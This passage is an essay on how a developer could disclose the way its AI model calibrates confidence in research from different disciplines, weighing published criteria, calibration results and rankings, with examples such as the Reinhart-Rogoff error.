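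Economists who opposed government spending cuts after the financial crisis had a similar complaint. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had reported that growth was much lower in countries with public debt above 90% of national income, and politicians in Europe and America cited the finding in support of cuts. In 2013 three researchers at the University of Massachusetts found a spreadsheet error and other problems in the analysis. Correcting these raised the high-debt group's estimated average growth from −0.1% to 2.2%. Growth was still slightly lower in countries with more debt, but it no longer dropped sharply above 90%.

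On the right, *The Irreproducibility Crisis of Modern Science*, by Randall and Welser, discusses unreliable research and its use in policy at length. An article in City Journal, a conservative magazine, states that most published findings are more likely to be false than true. This is too sweeping, because it applies a conclusion Ioannidis drew from a model to all research alike, although his own examples differed enormously in reliability. Distrusting all research equally is no more accurate than trusting it all equally. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, makes a similar point about the claim that science is slowing down, which rests on relatively weak evidence and is "easily weaponized".

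Much of this criticism would not apply to an assistant that distinguished large trials from small ones, and retested findings from new ones. Such an assistant wouldn't need to rank disciplines, but it would still have to express more doubt about some research than about other research. Some researchers will always resent that, even if the developer says nothing about it.

### Three ways to disclose

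A developer could let outsiders check its assistant by publishing its criteria, the assistant's calibration in each subject, or the ranking itself.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for raising or lowering confidence | What the assistant should consider | The assistant may not follow them |
| Measured calibration by subject | Whether its confidence matches outcomes | Too few known outcomes in most subjects |
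| The ranking of disciplines | Which defaults it starts from | People will quote it without the margins of error |

Criteria for setting confidence carry the least political risk and are the hardest to use against a discipline. A developer could state that an independent replication raises confidence a great deal, that a small sample lowers it, and that the assistant should describe questions of interpretation without giving a probability. Researchers in any field could then see what would raise the assistant's confidence in their work.

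But criteria can rank disciplines implicitly. An assistant that trusted only randomised trials would put astronomy and history near the bottom even if its criteria mentioned neither, much as Philip Morris's threshold would have excluded the evidence on second-hand smoke. A developer can also publish sensible criteria for a model that doesn't follow them. Outsiders could check for this with the test suggested earlier, which changes only the discipline on a study's label.

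Calibration results show how the assistant behaves, whatever its instructions. A developer might report that its assistant gave a set of new psychology claims 70% confidence, but only 55% of them replicated. This would show that the assistant was overconfident about psychology, not that psychologists did poor work. Some readers would still mistake a chart of calibration by subject for a ranking of subjects.

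Data are the greater obstacle. A developer needs about 385 claims with known outcomes to estimate a share near 50% to within 5 points either way, and it needs that many for each subject and confidence level it wants to check. SCORE tested only 274 claims across all six of its disciplines. For now, a developer could report rough figures for the social sciences as a whole, but hardly for sociology alone, and it could report no such figures for interpretations in history. Someone other than the developer should also choose the claims, for the reason Hickok gives about vendors that test themselves.

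A published ranking is the most direct form of disclosure, since anyone could compare it with new replication results. It is also the form most likely to mislead. Even if six disciplines were equally reliable, one would come last. In 1996, Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter warned that many positions in official league tables of schools and hospitals were too uncertain to mean much. The same is true of most positions in a ranking of disciplines, because there are so few replications.

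Most developers could give outsiders nearly everything they need by publishing their criteria and calibration, and a politician looking for something to cut would find much less to quote. But if an assistant does start from a default for each discipline, publishing only general criteria would mislead people about how it works. Its developer should publish the defaults too, as ranges with the number of tested claims behind each one, and group them by kind of study wherever possible, because it is fairer to doubt "small laboratory experiments" than "psychology" as a whole.
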